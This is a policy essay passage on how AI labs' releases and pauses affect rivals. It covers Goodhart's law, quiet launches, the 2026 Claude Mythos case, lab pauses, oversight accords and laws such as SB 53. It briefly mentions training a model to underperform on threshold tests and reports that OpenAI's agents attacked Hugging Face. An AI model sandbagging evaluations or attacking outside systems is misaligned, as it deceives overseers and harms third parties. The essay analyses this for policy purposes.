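A model's lead over the best public model, as in Anthropic's test of the gap, can be a poor guide to how rivals will react. A lab can calculate the lead in a day before launch, without forecasting reactions, and outsiders can check it afterwards. But a rule based on it would have allowed the release of both ChatGPT, which was hardly more capable than existing models, and R1, which trailed o1. It would have flagged Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caused no known alarm among rivals.

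A lab's lead over its rivals works better as a warning that they may learn something from the release, as they did from o1. But they may learn very little from even a large lead if it comes from using more chips, so the lab should also ask whether the release reveals a method or result that is new to them.

Expected publicity is a better predictor of rivals' alarm, but the betting pool at OpenAI suggests that labs can misjudge publicity by a factor of ten. The threat to a rival's revenue is easier to assess in advance. OpenAI could have seen that a chatbot might threaten Google's advertising business without predicting how popular ChatGPT would be. A lab also knows whether its product will be free, who can use it and whether people can download the weights.

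These facts could make a short checklist, with a full forecast for any release that raises a concern. ChatGPT would have needed a forecast because it was free and threatened Google's main business. But it is easy to write a checklist that catches ChatGPT after seeing its effects. Many of today's releases are also free or threaten a competitor's revenue, so the checklist would flag them too. A lab could use it to decide when to ask for a forecast, but would release very little if it held back everything the checklist flagged.

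## Would judging by effect reward quiet releases?

If a release counts as advancing the frontier only when rivals react to it, a lab can pass the test by changing the launch instead of the model. Anything that keeps rivals from noticing the release would count as restraint. The lab would lose some publicity but keep most of its customers, and it could still say that it kept its promise not to advance the frontier.

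In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them to steer the economy. The broader version, now called Goodhart's law, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a ministry ranks schools by average exam marks, for example, a school can raise its average by keeping weak pupils out of the exam. With AI releases, people care about how much sooner a release leads rivals to reach high capability. Outsiders can't observe this speedup, so they would judge a lab by signs such as leaked memos, hurried launches and headlines. The lab would then have a reason to reduce those signs, whether or not it reduced the speedup.

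### How to launch a model without much notice

Heron, the invented model from earlier, has an ECI of 170 when the best public model has 160. Its maker could draw less attention to it in several ways:

- It could publish few benchmark scores, so that journalists have nothing to compare and rivals have to run the tests themselves.
- It could sell Heron only to businesses, under contracts that forbid them to publish their results.
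- It could release the improvement in five monthly updates, at 162, 164, 166, 168 and 170. Each step is smaller than the usual uncertainty in a score.
- It could try Heron out under a code name on a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots.
- It could keep Heron for its own researchers, who might use it to build the next model faster. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait after training concerns this kind of use.

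If Heron's maker sells the model quietly and rivals keep to their schedules, it has kept an effect-based promise, but it is evading the promise if rivals hurry anyway and nobody outside can tell why. The quieter the launch, the less evidence outsiders have for telling these cases apart.

### What quiet gains and what it costs

A quiet release can slow the race between AI developers. The forecasters OpenAI consulted about GPT-4 expected a less publicised launch to reduce acceleration. A famous launch can also attract companies that weren't competing at all. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. If the source is right, ChatGPT's fame helped create one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

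Restricting access also makes copying harder, because a lab can't easily train on the answers of a model it isn't allowed to use. AI Under Heaven cites a former ByteDance researcher who says some Chinese labs have trained their models on Claude's answers to save time.

However, silence often only postpones a reaction. Suppose that learning about Heron would lead a rival to finish every twelve months of work in nine. If Heron's maker keeps the model secret for four months, the rival reaches each later milestone only one month later than after a public launch, because it speeds up just as much once it finds out. Secrecy matters more if the rival never finds out or if someone else would have alarmed it in the meantime.

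Rivals have many ways of finding out. Engineers change jobs and remember which methods worked. Business customers try several suppliers and tell each of them what the others offer. Documents leak, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

People outside the industry know less after a quiet release, because it doesn't get the thousands of users and independent researchers who look for faults the developer missed in a public one. Legislators may not know that they need to act, and companies may not know that criminals could soon have better tools. Competing labs have the strongest reasons and the most money to find out what Heron can do, so they may find out before the public does.

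### GPT-2 and the attention that withholding drew

A company can withhold a model quietly or publicly. Few people noticed that Anthropic had withheld Claude in 2022, because the company did not say so until the following year. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it said it would not release the full version, for fear that people would use it to write convincing misinformation. The decision "raised eyebrows", according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

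OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version was 8% of the full size, MIT Technology Review reported, and the next was about a quarter. A half-size version followed in August 2019, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Withholding the model did not stop others from building it. They could learn what they needed from OpenAI's published paper, so the announcement probably did more to spread the idea than any of the later releases.

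But some groups also copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face adopted staged release, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small version of its own text generator. By August, nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Larger models appeared before November, but OpenAI still finished its staged release as planned, to give other developers a test case.

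### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, Anthropic was quietly testing Claude Mythos, its most capable model, with some customers. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a draft announcement had been left in a publicly searchable data store, which Anthropic blamed on human error. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", so rivals learned both that it existed and what it was good at.

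Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but, citing the large increase in capabilities, said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the companies that could use it to find and repair faults in important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Google and Microsoft build their own AI models. Anthropic has not said whether their AI researchers could use Mythos, but the restriction may have hidden the model from the public better than from some competitors.

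The launch was restricted but not quiet. Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, the first time it had done so without making a model commercially available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described consternation among banks and reported that investors were offering to back Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion, more than double the level of two months earlier. Even officials in Beijing, who could not use Mythos, worried that the United States could turn it against China, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The case shows that a restricted release can still alarm rivals, though an unrestricted one might have alarmed them more.

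### What rivals did after Mythos

OpenAI released several cybersecurity models and a new general model over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the Mythos Preview announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Leak reveals Mythos | 12 days before |
| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users | 7 |
| 7 May | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | 30 |
| 22 June | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, still restricted | 76 |
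| 26 June | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 | 80 |

The press treated these launches as replies. InternetUA's *Відповідь Mythos* ("the answer to Mythos", 2026) reported that the full GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software bugs, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Deutscher (2026) used the same framing in the headline *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*.

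However, OpenAI had begun some of this work before Mythos became public. In February it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave selected organisations more permissive models for defensive work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two days after Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already finalising a restricted cybersecurity product, and Fortune (2026) mentioned reports that it was preparing a general model that could match Mythos. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by adjusting an existing model to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs. In the 19 days after the leak, it could have made such changes or finished them sooner than planned, but it could not have developed a new general model.

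Mythos may therefore have led OpenAI to release GPT-5.4-Cyber earlier, but the evidence doesn't show that it sped up OpenAI's development. The June releases are even harder to interpret because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 and a public sister model, Fable 5, earlier that month.

Days after the two models came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled access. Zhipu responded by announcing that it would release its most advanced model openly. Its co-founder, Jie Tang, set the launch for 5:21, apparently to mock Anthropic's statement that it had received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to Thorbecke's *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*. Zhipu must have built the model beforehand, but it chose to release it then because a competitor's models had become unavailable. In the same month, Tang promised a Chinese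 model as good as Mythos by the end of the year, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported.

### Counting candour against a lab

If judging by effect rewards silence, it also penalizes labs for frank warnings. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models. One publishes a long report on what its model can do and urges software companies to prepare, which alarms its rivals. The other says nothing. Judged by effect, only the first lab has advanced the frontier.

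People argue about whether such warnings are sincere. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos and compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a similar point about the industry's warnings of extinction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

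Alexander's second point is good evidence of sincerity, but sincerity doesn't help the lab under a rule that judges only effects. A sincere warning can frighten rivals and impress investors as much as a cynical one. Unlike an advertisement, it can also give outside researchers useful information. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, researchers at the security firm Aisle found that widely available models could already detect some of the vulnerabilities it had uncovered, Axios reported. They could make that comparison only because Anthropic had described some of its findings.

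### Possible repairs

A lab could tell auditors or governments what its model can do without announcing it publicly. OpenAI did something like this when it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test models. Officials can then prepare while rivals learn less. But the public has to trust assessments it cannot read, and each additional person who knows the results could leak them. Governments also need staff who can understand the results, and may have their own reasons to keep quiet about a model that is good at breaking into computers.

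Another fix is to add a capability threshold to the effect-based rule, so that a release counts as advancing the frontier if it speeds up rivals *or* if the model passes the threshold. Heron would pass the threshold however it was launched, and Wren, the weaker model that alarmed everybody, would still count because of its effect on rivals. If a release had to meet both conditions, Heron's maker could still avoid having it counted by launching quietly.

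Goodhart's law applies to thresholds too, so a lab can train a model to do badly on the chosen tests or stop just short of the limit. The combined rule also holds back strong models that no rival would have raced to match. And it does not help a frank lab, whose warnings would still count against it if rivals reacted. If every lab had to disclose the same facts, candour would hurt the frank lab less, because rivals would already expect a report from everyone and no lab could stay silent.

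### What the law already requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so they have to report some information even if they release nothing.

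Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any outside party, so a lab that sells only to businesses still has a duty to publish. But a lab that improves its model in small steps can argue that no single step is a substantial modification. The law also exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, which may cover unnamed test versions. And labs have no obligation to publish comparisons with their competitors.

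SB 53 aims to produce more evidence about AI risks for later laws, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. It lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. In September 2026 California added rules for AI auditors, who will have to register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that developers don't have to commission an audit, though having one may reduce their legal liability. In November the state recommended further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

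New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Until then, the state cannot use it to penalise a developer for staying silent.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training has used more than \(10^{25}\) computing operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models offered on the European market, so they may not cover a model a lab uses only for its own research.

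The main trigger in both SB 53 and the AI Act is the computing power used in training, which a lab cannot reduce by launching quietly. Neither law uses competitors' reactions as a test.

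## Do rivals slow down when one lab holds back?

If a release makes rivals hurry, holding back should make them hurry less, though not necessarily by the same amount. A release can frighten rivals, prove that a method works, or disclose how to use it. A lab that pauses can relieve the fear, but its rivals will still know what they have already learned.

Rivals might also see a pause as a chance to get ahead, as Karnofsky thought they would if Anthropic slowed down. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, a country that reacts to its rival's speed slows down when the rival does. The formula for a rival's gain would give a negative number if Richardson's equations hold, and zero or a positive number if Karnofsky is right. The second half of 2026 offers a first test, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back.

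### What the labs held back

The labs gave similar reasons: they wanted stronger security, monitoring and alignment before they trained or released more capable models.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time, and the company later said it had restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it kept training at a smaller scale and later pointed out that the pause had not halted all research. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

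Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By mid-September, Meta had delayed a model in its Muse family, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. From 20 September it stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

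Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, reports that Anthropic had already listed the training delay as a risk factor in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

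| What a lab held back | When | When outsiders learned | Rivals' launches during the pause or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks in summer | 18 August | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | 31 August | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | About 25 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
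| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | 28 September | Four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to 18 November), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | November to January or later | 26 October | Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

### Did anyone slow down, speed up or keep to plan?

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI began its September pause and about three days before the public heard of it. Unless Anthropic had private information, it didn't know about the pause, so the launch doesn't show whether it would slow down in response. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access, about five days after the news. Google could have moved the announcement by a few days but must have trained the model long before.

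The pause was also too short to reveal much, since it became public only about six days before it ended. Even if every rival had stopped work when the news came out and restarted on the same day as OpenAI, each would have lost less than a week. Outsiders' estimates of a lab's schedule can easily be wrong by months, so they could not have detected the delay.

Google's later launches are harder to interpret. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. By Google's account, the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Four launches in about five weeks look like an attempt to take advantage of OpenAI's decision to shelve a model. But Google may have planned them all before September, as several sizes or versions of one model family, and its schedule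 is not public. The launches do show that OpenAI's decision did not lead Google to stop launching models.

No lab has publicly said that it postponed a launch or a training run because a rival had paused. The closest case is Anthropic's training delay, which it decided on some time before 26 October. If it decided before 23 October, it may have thought that OpenAI was still paused, and OpenAI had by then given up its planned October release. Both would have made a delay easier. Amodei instead said that Anthropic acted on its own initiative to hold itself to a higher standard. That could be true even if OpenAI's situation made the delay easier.

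Tech Trenches reports that in October Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic would have kept its lead if rivals had slowed as much as it did, so his account suggests that they kept to their schedules or sped up. But Amodei has an interest in stressing the downsides of caution. Anthropic also announced the model in April, which may have spurred rivals even though few people could use it. The case suggests that withholding a model doesn't preserve a lead, but we can't tell from it what rivals would have done if they hadn't known about the model.

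Anthropic's own pace also affects whether rivals slow down. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. At double its former speed, Anthropic would be back on its old schedule six weeks after restarting, even if the six-week delay had stopped all progress, which it did not. A rival watching its models would see little sign that it had held back, and so would have little reason to slow down.

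### Matched words and changed dates

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter signed by employees of the AI companies, asked for the means to slow down later, so it didn't commit any company to a date. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don’t want a pause". He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down at some point, with a third party's support.

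In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote that labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- Each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

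Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would change rivals' schedules the most, but Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is presumably part of the difficulty, since competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let in outside evaluators, matching the one step that did not require anyone to delay training or launches. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the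 Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support.

Zuckerberg suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay of its Muse model, ETV Bharat reported. He presumably meant that each company could judge for itself when to wait. Unlike Zuckerberg, Musk had joined the call to slow down, but he had not announced any change of date.

Anthropic's next launch came ten days after Amodei's essay. Critics found this hypocritical, though he had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company can launch a finished model while slowing work on its successor. But his definition makes his promise to pace hard to test, because almost any launch is consistent with it.

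The promise about evaluators has had visible results. In October Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, which published findings in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems found during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. thezvi judged that neither lab had fully given evaluators the access an employee would have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

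OpenAI promised the same measure almost immediately after its main rival did, which is still the best evidence in 2026 for Amodei's claim that a careful lab can get others to follow its example. It helped that the measure was less of a burden than a delay, and that a company refusing it would have faced questions about what it was hiding.

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits again. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors, and Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Altman wrote that these limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Tech Trenches noted that OpenAI's proposal had no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It also included no wait comparable to the one that came with Amodei's proposal,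 the 14 days before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research.

Tech Trenches describes a pledge Anthropic made earlier in 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. Its autumn delay did not depend on rivals, so the company had become willing to slow down alone. Even so, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Prospectuses list many things that may never happen, but this warning makes sense only if Anthropic thought its rivals might not slow down with it.

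### After the White House accord

The signatories of the 29 September accord jointly promised several of these measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Meta also signed, despite Zuckerberg's view of a joint slowdown. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

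On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These oversight deadlines are the first dates that all six companies share, but none of them limits when a company may train or release a model, so a lab could meet them all without slowing down.

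### What a few months can show

Autumn launches mostly reflect decisions that labs made in spring and summer. If Google had responded to OpenAI's September pause by postponing its next big training run, the delay might not be visible until 2027, when an expected model failed to appear. Launches can show within weeks that a lab has released a model earlier than planned, but a slowdown in development takes much longer to appear.

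In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have slowed because they learned of the same danger, without either reacting to the other. These two explanations are hard to tell apart, and Richardson had the same difficulty in explaining why countries' arms spending rose together.

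The labs also paused for their own reasons, so the pauses are poor tests of how rivals respond when a lab holds back. A rival that sees a competitor stop to repair its security may expect it to return soon and be stronger than before. Anthropic said its delay had let it move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues. A rival would have more reason to slow down if a lab announced in advance that it would stay behind for a year, but no lab did so in 2026.

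Outsiders can't check the size of the delays either. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Its author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators who already work inside a lab could record planned training dates before anyone changes them.

The length of the waits may explain why labs mostly hold back alone and briefly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits total at most 12 weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" he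 hoped for in September.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei also thinks US labs seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year, and the US labs are even closer to each other. If no rival slowed down, even the 14-day waits could use up most of a typical lead over another US lab, and the longer waits could use up the lead over Chinese developers.
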